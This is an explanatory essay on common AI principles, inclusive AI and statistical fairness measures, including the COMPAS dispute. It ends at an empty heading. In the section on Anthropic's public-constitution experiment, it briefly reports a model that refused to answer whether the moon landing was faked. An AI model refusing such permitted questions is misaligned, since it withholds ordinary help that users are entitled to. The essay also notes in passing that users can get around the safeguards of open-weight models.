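# Inclusive, unbiased, safe, secure and transparent AI: what the agreed principles mean and how far the agreement goes

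## Where the common list of AI principles comes from

AI principles are short, general statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Since about 2016, companies, governments, universities and campaign groups have published many of them, often repeating that AI should be inclusive, unbiased, safe, secure and transparent. The lists overlap partly because later drafters copied from earlier ones, but their wording differs, sometimes in ways that matter.

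### What the principles apply to

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set during training, rather than on instructions a programmer wrote. These numbers are called weights, or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on releasing powerful models, explains that they adjust how the model prioritises different parts of its input. For most practical purposes, having the weights means having the model. Most published principles are about AI systems, which are what people actually use, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. A system consists of a model plus the software, settings and safeguards around it.

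A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to do many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, a model adaptable to many tasks counts as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold and lets the boundary move with the technology, and even with the tools and permissions that people give a model. A numerical threshold is easy to check but goes out of date, while a definition based on capability stays current but leads to arguments about which models it covers.

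An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because the developer tends to withhold the training data and the training pipeline, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. A company can release a model's weights at any time but cannot recall the copies afterwards, and users can then get around the safeguards. *AI openness*, a 2025 post for policymakers, reports that more than half of the foundation models on the market that year were open-weight. In August 2026 the British government's AI institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

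### Principles, rules, standards and laws

A principle states an aim but gives no test for whether it has been met. Microsoft, for example, defines fairness with the sentence "AI systems should treat all people fairly," and nobody could fail a product on that sentence alone. A rule is narrower and specifies what to do in a given kind of case, for example never to release a hiring tool before comparing its error rates for men and women. A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing or measuring such a thing, so that two testers should get the same answer. A law can contain any of these, and a court or regulator has the power to enforce them.

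A document's name is a poor guide to its type. The "Responsible AI Standard" in Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* is a set of company-wide rules for applying Microsoft's own principles, so it is a rulebook in the terms above. Most well-known lists of principles are soft law, meaning published commitments and guidelines that no court enforces directly.

People who write about these lists usually name four stakeholder groups: industry, government, academia and civil society. Civil society covers organised groups that are neither state nor business, such as charities, unions and campaign groups. Official definitions are wider. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, defines a stakeholder as anyone involved in AI systems or affected by them, even indirectly.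 This includes someone whose loan application a bank's model has turned down. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adds the media, equality bodies and youth groups, among others. The usual four are the groups that take part in drafting the texts. Most people affected by AI have no part in the drafting and rely on one of those groups to speak for them.

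### How the lists multiplied

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published ten rules for AI in June 2016. In the same year the Partnership on AI, whose members included Microsoft, IBM, Facebook, Google and Amazon, issued a set of tenets. According to Fortune (2020), some critics accused the Partnership of using its influence to weaken government regulation. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Asilomar AI Principles, the University of Montreal issued the Montreal Declaration, and a global union federation released its top ten principles. Google and Microsoft published company principles in 2018.

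Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, collected 27 lists from these years, thirteen from academia, non-profits and other non-governmental bodies, ten from industry and only four from governments. The researchers already noticed that drafters could use the same word for different aims. One drafter asks for transparency to check whether a decision was fair, another to trace a failure and keep the system under control. The Asilomar principles have a separate entry for each of these aims, while most other lists include only one or combine them.

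Governments followed in May 2019, when the OECD adopted its AI principles. More than 70 similar documents had appeared in the previous three years, according to *From What to How* (2019). The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a survey of 84 such documents, 88% of which dated from after 2016.

By then drafters had many earlier texts to borrow from. A month after the OECD vote, leaders of the G20, a group that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international examples shows that Brazil's national AI strategy repeats the OECD headings almost word for word. It also shows that the European Union's binding AI Act refers back to non-binding ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group wrote in 2019. In *DCO Principles for Ethical AI* (2025),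 the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, states that it built its seven principles on earlier international agreements, but neither safety nor security has a heading there, and reliability is included under accountability.

This copying should lower our estimate of how much independent agreement there is. Brazil helped adopt the OECD text and then reused its headings at home, so counting both documents as support for "transparency" counts much the same decision twice. But copying also spread the wording to governments that had no part in the original drafting, some of which might never have written principles from scratch.

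### Four texts and their legal standing

The OECD's list began with a group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, academia, civil society, trade unions and the technical community. A committee of government delegates used the group's work to draft the text, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. All 36 countries then in the OECD agreed to it, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (O'Toole, 2019, *AI 'must put people first'*). The list is a Recommendation, which, unlike an OECD Decision, does not bind members. The OECD describes it as "a political commitment", with an expectation that governments "will do their best". The organisation has revised the text twice, in 2023 to update its definition of an AI system, and in May 2024 to add, among other things, a call for ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

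UNESCO's Recommendation has the widest backing of any of these texts. According to UNESCO, all 193 member states adopted it by acclamation, meaning without a counted vote. Fewer negotiated it. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records 102 member states at the two drafting sessions. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, was not a member at the time and attended as an observer. Member states are to apply the text "on a voluntary basis".

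The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a pledge that organisations sign. Its first five signatories, on 28 February 2020, were the Pontifical Academy for Life (a Vatican body), Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry, according to the Rome Call's page *The call*. They promised to "follow and comply with" six principles. This is stronger language than either intergovernmental text contains, but no court enforces it, and Fortune predicted at the time that critics would find the Call vague and lacking in enforcement. Fortune also noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed. IBM says the same six principles appear in its own Principles for Trust and Transparency, so it did not have to change its stated principles to sign.

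Microsoft's six principles are one company's policy. No outside party had to approve them, and Microsoft can reword them when it likes.

For each of the five words, the table gives the corresponding term in each text and the phrase that comes closest to defining it.

| | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | UNESCO (2021) | Rome Call for AI Ethics (2020) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inclusive** | Inclusive growth: "advancing inclusion of underrepresented populations" | Diversity and inclusiveness: "active participation of all individuals or groups" | Inclusion: "must not discriminate against anyone" | Inclusiveness: "should empower everyone and engage people" |
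| **Unbiased** | Fairness, under human rights: "non-discrimination and equality" | Fairness and non-discrimination: avoid "discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes" | Impartiality: "must not follow or create biases" | Fairness: "should treat all people fairly" |
| **Safe** | Safety: no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" | Safety: avoid "unwanted harms" | No such term; Reliability: "AI must be reliable" | Reliability and safety: "should perform reliably and safely" |
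| **Secure** | Security: same wording as for safety | Security: avoid "vulnerabilities to attack" | Security and privacy: "must be secure" | Privacy and security: "should be secure and respect privacy" |
| **Transparent** | Transparency and explainability: "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" | Transparency and explainability: "appropriate information to the respective addressees" | Transparency: "must be understandable to all" | Transparency: "should be understandable" |

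None of the four uses "unbiased" as a heading. The Rome Call has the closest term, "impartiality", and the other three use "fairness". The difference matters because a fair decision may treat people differently for a good reason, while an impartial one sounds as though it should not favor anyone. The word "bias" occurs only once in the OECD's five principles, in a list of risks under accountability, where the phrase "harmful bias" allows that some bias may be harmless.

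The meaning of "inclusive" varies the most across the table's columns. The OECD links it to economic growth and reducing inequality. UNESCO treats it as a value, which is more abstract than its principles and sits above them, and links it to participation. It puts access to the benefits of AI under fairness. The Rome Call has two versions of inclusion. *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* links it to the needs of all human beings, "so that everyone can benefit". The shorter version in the table only bans discrimination, which is hard to distinguish from impartiality two lines further down.

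Only the Rome Call lacks a word for "safe". Its nearest term, "reliable", is a weak substitute, because a chatbot that gives accurate instructions for making a poison every time a user asks is reliable but not safe. The OECD and UNESCO both use "safe", but the OECD principles rule out only "unreasonable" risk, so some risk is acceptable. UNESCO's text says harms should be "avoided", "prevented and eliminated", which nobody can fully achieve with any technology. Many of the same governments approved both.

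Only UNESCO names attack as the threat that security should address. Microsoft and the Rome Call pair security with privacy, and Microsoft's longer explanation mentions only requirements that data not leak. Read literally, those requirements would cover a stolen customer file but not a stolen model, or a model that an attacker tricks into misusing its access.

It is unclear what "transparent" applies to. In Microsoft's one-line version, the system should be understandable, whereas in the longer gloss, the people who build it should be open about its uses and limits. A company could be open in this way without having an understandable system, by admitting that it does not know how its model reaches an answer. The two intergovernmental texts tie disclosure to context, so different audiences can receive different information. The Rome Call's phrase "to all" has no such limit, although its fuller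 2020 wording was softer, requiring systems to be explainable "in principle".

### Australia's list, 2019 to 2025

Lists like these also go out of date. In November 2019 the Australian government published eight voluntary principles that cover all the ideas behind the five words. Fairness, for instance, meant that systems "should be inclusive and accessible" and should not discriminate unfairly. In 2024 the government added a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails". On 21 October 2025 it merged both into the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). The web page for the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) is still up, but its introduction now describes the principles in the past tense, saying they "guided" businesses and "were part of" a national commitment.

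The guidance has six practices in place of the eight principles. An organisation should name the people accountable for its AI, work out whom each system may affect, and manage the risks. It should also tell people what they need to know about the AI it uses, test systems before launch and monitor them afterwards, and make sure a person can always step in.

None of the five words appears in the headings of the six practices. However, in a video on the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) page, its executive director, Lee Hickin, said that the practices "maintain alignment" with the ethics principles, and the Australian Government's *Essential AI practices* page repeats the point. The old principles mostly described what a good AI system is like, while the new practices are tasks for an organisation. Transparency now partly means keeping a register of every AI system in use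 and telling people when they are dealing with one. Security means extending the firm's existing cybersecurity practices to AI and running stress tests in which someone deliberately tries to break the system. Fairness means assessing which groups a system may affect, with particular attention to vulnerable ones, and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

It is much easier to check whether a firm has completed a task than whether its AI has a quality such as fairness. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether a firm keeps an AI register, but whether a hiring tool on that register is fair is as hard to settle as it was in 2019. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells firms to look out for "unfair decisions", but the introductory version of its guidance gives no measure for recognising them.

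## Inclusive AI as access, equal performance and a say in decisions

The meaning of "inclusive" varies so much across the four texts above mostly because the word covers three ideas. The first is access, which means that people can get an AI system and afford to use it. The second is equal performance, which means that the system works equally well for people whatever their language, dialect or disability. The third is a say in how developers design the system and who governs it.

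An AI system can provide access, equal performance or a say in decisions without providing the other two. A free chatbot that answers in broken Mongolian is accessible but performs badly. A captioning tool that handles every accent for $300 a month performs well, but many deaf people could not afford it. A farmers' cooperative could have full control of a model that gives poor advice and that few members have the phones to run.

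### What the Seoul Declaration and the business lobby mean

Leaders of ten countries and the European Union used the word "inclusive" in the title of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published, but they did not define it. They come closest to access, with a call to "bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries". They also want policies that promote "linguistic" diversity, but do not promise that systems will work equally well in every language. They undertake to include a wide range of stakeholders "in conversations around AI governance", but not to give them a say in decisions.

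The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a worldwide business federation, uses "inclusive AI" mostly to mean access. Its *Achieving inclusive AI* (2025) lists eight building blocks, including electricity, internet connections, data, computing power and skills. Under "local innovation", the ICC asks developers of large language models to contribute to models for under-represented languages, but it sets no standard for how good those models should be. It wants governments to draw on the expertise of "those responsible for the innovation" when making policy, which in practice largely means companies. The paper discusses citizens mainly in a passage on public awareness, where the ICC recommends campaigns to "dispel myths" and hopes that local voices will shape policy.

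Access is also the meaning that best suits the federation's members, because wider access brings them customers. If people had a real say, they might decide that they don't want the product.

### Who uses AI

The most detailed figures by country come from Microsoft, which sells AI products. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft based the estimates on anonymised data about the use of its own software, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. The estimated share was 17.8% worldwide and highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 70.1%, followed by Singapore, at 63.4%. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%.

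Microsoft also compares the Global North, roughly the richer countries, with the Global South. The table adds the second-quarter figures from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next update. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
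| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide in AI adoption as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio between the adoption rates of the two halves of the world has barely changed, so adoption is growing at about the same proportional rate in both.

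Most of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South seems to come from differences in internet access and digital skills. By Microsoft's figures, 65.7% of people in the South have internet access and 48.2% have basic digital skills, against 90.1% and 70.1% in the North. If only people with those skills use AI, then 39% of skilled people in the North use it and 32% in the South. Raising the South's rate to 39% would lift the share of its whole population using AI only to about 19%. Extending networks would not be enough to fix this. ICC points out that they already cover over 95% of the world's population, yet some 2.6 billion people remain unconnected or poorly connected, mainly for other reasons. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that poorer countries adapt cheap "small AI", built for particular tasks, to local languages and needs instead of building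 frontier models.

These numbers have weaknesses. Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). This affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, several of which show identical values, so the measurement is weakest in a region where access is probably among the worst. Use also differs from access. Americans use AI at about half the rate of Singaporeans, but the share of Americans who could use it is unlikely to be half as large. Finally, the headline share counts people on free plans the same as subscribers to the best available model, which leaves out much of what "afford" ought to mean.

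### How well models work in different languages

Access and performance affect each other, since people have little reason to use a system that handles their language badly. South Korea's share of AI users grew by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft links part of the rise to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than its predecessors. In Japanese, OpenAI's models scored about 50% on a general-knowledge exam in 2023 and about 80% in 2024, and the gap with English fell from 20 points to 9. On a harder version of the exam, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. It is plausible that better Japanese increased use, but Microsoft cannot separate its effect from that of new government policies.

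AI models learn largely from web text, so they have less to learn from in languages that are scarce online. English alone accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but little presence on the web. Japanese, by contrast, has a great deal of text online.

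Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested 53 models on 30 languages, from English to Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. In one task, a model translated English sentences into another language and back again, and a panel of three AI judges compared the result with the original. Professional annotators checked the judges' work. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 (where 1 is perfect) with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Models did much worse in languages with little web text, but the gap shrank with each generation of models.

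In the other task, models had to spot grammatical errors involving features that English lacks. The best score was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score exaggerates the problem somewhat, because linguists deliberately kept the sentences that models found hardest. Still, the models mostly failed by accepting incorrect sentences, so someone who relies on a chatbot to check a job application would not learn of those errors. Burkert and colleagues work for RWS, which sells language services and so could benefit from finding that models still need help.

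*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) also tests models by translating text into another language and back, and it shows large differences between them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 in the judges' scores on languages with plenty of text and 79.4 on those with little. The next-best model averaged 64.4 on the languages with little text. A claim that AI works in a given language may therefore be true of only one of two leading products.

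Averages can also hide complete failures. *Left Behind* (2026), a study of 2,000 model responses, found that models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The worst performer, the only model designed specifically to cover many languages, sometimes replied in a related language instead of the one it was supposed to use.

All of this concerns languages that somebody has tested. *Nsanku* (2026), a translation benchmark for 43 Ghanaian languages, reports that 42 of them had never appeared in a major multilingual translation test. M-GATE covers more small languages than most tests, but only those with a settled written standard. This rules out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. The rule is reasonable, since nobody can mark an answer wrong without agreeing on what is right, but it systematically excludes speakers who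 have no state or academy to set a standard.

Tests of standard written language also reveal little about dialect, which has to be tested in speech. The best-known result, now old, comes from *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), in which Koenecke and colleagues ran recordings of Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All of the speakers were using English, so a benchmark that compares languages would have missed the difference.

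### Arnstein's ladder

A say in decisions is harder to measure than access or performance. The usual starting point is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban renewal. She had seen officials call almost anything participation, including meetings that changed nothing, and proposed ranking each arrangement by how much power it gave the people it was meant to involve. The AI examples in the table are not from her paper.

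| Rung | What participants get | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | They run the programme | A community owns a model and hires the engineers |
| 7. Delegated power | They have the final word on some decisions | A users' board can veto a release |
| 6. Partnership | They share decisions through negotiation | The board and the company must both approve |
| 5. Placation | They get a few seats or an advisory role | Two patients join a hospital's AI advisory council |
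| 4. Consultation | Organisers ask for their views | A company surveys its users |
| 3. Informing | Organisers tell them what will happen | A company publishes its policy |
| 2. Therapy | Organisers treat their attitudes as the problem | A campaign sets out to cure the public's fear of AI |
| 1. Manipulation | They lend their names to a finished plan | A company lists a charity as a "partner" after one meeting |

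Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of the ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The most important division is between placation and partnership, because below partnership the organisers can hear every objection and still go ahead unchanged. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs, and "citizens" and "the powerful" each include people who want different things.

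On this scale, the Seoul leaders' "conversations" guarantee no more than consultation. The business federation's campaigns to dispel myths would count as informing, or one rung lower if the organisers have decided in advance that people's worries are myths.

### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project let 1,002 members of the American public write principles for a chatbot. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a model judges which of two responses better fits a list of principles, and the developer uses those judgements in training. The developer normally writes the list itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment and its results.

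The participants were a representative sample of US adults by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not track. The researchers also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because earlier trials with such people had produced poor data. This excluded people who might be affected by AI without ever having read about it.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start and required each person to cast up to 30 votes before adding one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant, 275 statements remained. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, on the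 grounds that the model could not do so.

To choose among the rest, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted participants into opinion groups by how they had voted, and found two. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95% of one group and 60% of the other liked a statement, it scored 0.57. The cut-off was 0.723, so this statement would fail despite a clear majority in both groups. Even 90% and 80% would fall just short. The bar was therefore much higher than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula does not protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. If all 20 wheelchair users in a sample of 1,000 rejected a statement, its score would hardly change.

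The researchers kept enough statements to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which was 95, then merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. It included a principle about being adaptable to people with disabilities, which had no real counterpart in Anthropic's.

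They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public constitution and the other using Anthropic's. The two performed almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a relatively large improvement on disability. It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

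Human raters, however, slightly preferred the company's version for harmlessness, by a margin that was only just statistically significant, although the paper's abstract calls the two versions equivalent. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not tested how far such a model follows any specific principle.

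On the ladder, this is consultation, though an unusually careful example. Within the experiment, participants had more influence than survey respondents usually do, because a formula turned their votes into training instructions. But Anthropic and its partner chose the question, the sample, the moderation rules and the cut-off. Huang and colleagues report no release of the public's model to users, and participants could not have insisted on one.

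OpenAI reported a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked about 1,000 people around the world to compare chatbot responses to difficult requests, checked their preferences against its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and then changed parts of the Spec. This went further than Anthropic's experiment in one respect, because OpenAI used the results to change a policy for models in public use. But it was still consultation, because OpenAI decided which of the suggested changes to adopt.

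### Is consultation without power worth having?

Sloane and colleagues argued in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that exercises like these can do harm. They distinguish between participation as work, such as labelling images for little or no pay, participation as consultation, and participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real shift in power. They use the term "participation-washing" for cases where a company consults people briefly but claims the moral credit due for participation as justice. They argue that this gives the product legitimacy and makes it harder for critics to object, because "the community was involved".

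In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues distinguish including people from letting them participate. A person whose posts end up in a training set is in some sense included, but never had a choice. They also warn that the powerful can co-opt participation, and that it cannot be a cure-all. Huang and colleagues cite this work and plainly shared its concerns. They wrote that they took seriously the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy", and declined to claim that their sample represented the will of the American public.

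The reply is that even weak participation catches mistakes. For example, a sample of ordinary Americans proposed the accessibility principle, which the company's own list had left out, and the resulting model did better on disability. Any Kazakh speaker could quickly have told a developer that its chatbot was replying in the wrong language. People don't need a veto to report such a mistake, and users benefit once the developer fixes it.

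This seems right, but it works only for errors that the developer also wants to fix. If residents object to a system's purpose rather than its mistakes, a survey gives them no way to stop it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen without the consultation. Consultation is an improvement if people would otherwise be ignored, but it leaves them worse off if they were close to winning a binding vote and get a survey instead. Either way, the company should claim no more legitimacy than the level of participation supports. An easy check is whether anyone outside the company could have stopped the release.

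### Two hard cases

A face-recognition system can identify members of an ethnic minority as accurately as everyone else and still be used by the police to track that minority. An internal Huawei report from 2018, which the research firm IPVM published in 2020, described a test of a camera system that could raise an alarm when it detected a Uyghur face. Equal error rates count as a success for inclusion on a benchmark, but higher accuracy harms the people being tracked in at least one way, because fewer of them can escape notice. It also spares some of them from mistaken arrest, so making the system less accurate would not help them much either.

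Equal performance benefits people when a system serves them, as a translator or a captioning tool does. When police use a system on people, the police are the users, and good performance benefits them. The people a system is used on most need a say in whether anyone uses it at all, and no level of accuracy can replace that.

The other case is harder, because the people affected do gain something. A company finds many hours of recordings in a small language, trains a speech model on them without asking, and releases it for free. Speakers gain access to a tool that works in their language, perhaps for the first time, but they had no say. Some will be delighted, while others may object that the recordings include prayers or family histories, or that a foreign company is profiting from their language.

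Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from volunteers to build its own speech recognition for the Māori language. It refused to hand the data to outside companies and wrote a licence under which the data should benefit Māori people. This degree of community control is close to the top of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. However, speakers may wait longer for tools than if a large company had built them.

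It also leaves open who may agree on behalf of a language. A broadcaster can speak for its volunteers, but it is not clear that it can speak for everyone who uses the language, and many small languages have no organisation that could negotiate. Requiring every speaker's consent would let any one of them block a tool that the others want, but accepting consent from anyone would let a company choose whoever is most willing to give it. Asking a recognised local body first, where one exists, seems a reasonable minimum. This matters most before release, because a company cannot recall published weights.

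## Unbiased as fair treatment of different groups

In AI principles, "unbiased" usually means that a system should not treat people unfairly because of their race, sex or a similar trait. Sometimes it also means that the system should not take political sides, which raises different questions. In statistics, bias means systematic error, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, and a system can be free of this kind of bias and still treat people unfairly.

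Developers of a model that predicts which offenders will commit another crime cannot observe crimes directly, so they use arrests. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines recidivism (reoffending) as future arrest. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 offenders in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, but the police catch half of them in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and a quarter in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%. A model that reproduces those rates exactly is an unbiased predictor of arrest, but it rates offenders in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky even though reoffending is equally common in both. If the police then send more patrols there, next year's arrests will seem to confirm the model.

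More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the fault is in what the records measure. The same thing can happen in hiring, where a model trained on a firm's past promotions learns to predict whom that firm promotes. If the firm's managers used to pass over women, an accurate model will pass over them too.

### Three measures of group fairness

Group fairness requires some statistic of a system's decisions or errors to be equal across groups of people. Most of these statistics are calculated from a table that compares the system's predictions with what turned out to be true.

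| | Tool flags the person | Tool does not flag the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Person has the property** | Correct flag | Missed case |
| **Person does not have it** | False alarm | Correct clearance |

The property might be future arrest, a disease or the ability to do a job. The share of a group that truly has it is the group's base rate. Three requirements are common:

- **Equal selection rates.** The tool flags the same share of each group.
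- **Equal error rates.** Among people without the property, the tool wrongly flags the same share of each group (the false positive rate, or FPR). Among people with it, the tool misses the same share of each group (the false negative rate, or FNR).
- **Equal predictive value.** Among the people the tool flags, the same share of each group truly has the property (the positive predictive value, or PPV).

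Equal selection rates are the easiest to check, because the check doesn't require knowing which decisions were correct. But an employer can have equal selection rates and still treat women unfairly, for example by interviewing the best 20% of the men and a random 20% of the women. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the measure as well suited to jobs and university admissions, where a law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

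A tool can rarely satisfy the other two at once, though both seem like common sense. An innocent person should not face a higher risk of a false alarm because of their group, and a flag should be equally reliable whoever receives it.

### Why the measures conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN true cases, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Since correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false alarms. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the property gives the formula in Chouldechova's paper:

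FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups, the second and third factors are the same too. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates.

In this example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the tool has a positive predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups.

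| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 40 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| Correct clearances | 400 | 760 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| PPV | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| FNR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| FPR | 100/500 = **20%** | 40/800 = **5%** |

The tool is four times as likely to falsely flag a person without the property in group A as in group B, even though its flags are equally reliable in both groups and it misses the same share of true cases in each.

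The developer could equalize the false positive rates, but only by creating another inequality. Raising group B's rate to 20% would produce 160 false alarms alongside its 160 correct flags, so a flag would be right 50% of the time in group B, compared with 80% in group A. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping its PPV at 80% would leave 100 correct flags and 25 false alarms, so the tool would miss 80% of the true cases in that group.

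Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that among people with a score of 30%, about 30% of each group turn out to be true cases. The second is that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are not true cases also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so a human judge who estimates risk faces the same conflict.

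When groups have equal base rates, the conflict is easy to avoid, but the resulting tool may not be useful. A developer could meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, equal to the base rate, but that score would not help tell people apart. With yes-or-no flags, the conflict can also be avoided when base rates differ if the tool never raises a false alarm. Its FPR is then zero in every group, even if it misses some true cases, but few real tools avoid false alarms entirely.

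### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous because of COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, ProPublica journalists analysed scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low-risk.

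Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants. Other researchers checked the individual scores and found them calibrated. Both replies and ProPublica's figures were correct, but the two sides used different definitions of fairness.

In the data Chouldechova reanalysed, 51% of the 3,696 Black defendants and 39% of the 2,454 white defendants reoffended. With these rates, her formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants even if PPV and FNR are equal for both groups. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Some critics had said ProPublica set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, at scores above 4, but a large gap remained when Chouldechova raised it to 7.

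Northpointe therefore could not have removed the gap in false alarms through better programming alone while keeping its ratings equally reliable. The gap could still have been harmful. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence, the average difference in sentence between two groups, among people who will not reoffend, equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With the rates in the table above and a penalty of 12 extra months, such people in group A would serve 1.8 months more on average than those in group B. The concern is different when officials use a score to decide who gets help, because people the tool misses lose out, while those it flags wrongly may benefit.

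The base rates are also open to doubt, because they come from the kind of records that heavier policing inflates. If the police were more likely to arrest a Black reoffender than a white one, the records overstate the ratio between the two groups' reoffending rates. Ratings that looked equally reliable for both groups as predictions of arrest may then have been less reliable for one group as predictions of crime. No formula can settle what to do about that, since fairness, as Chouldechova puts it, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

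### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes in law

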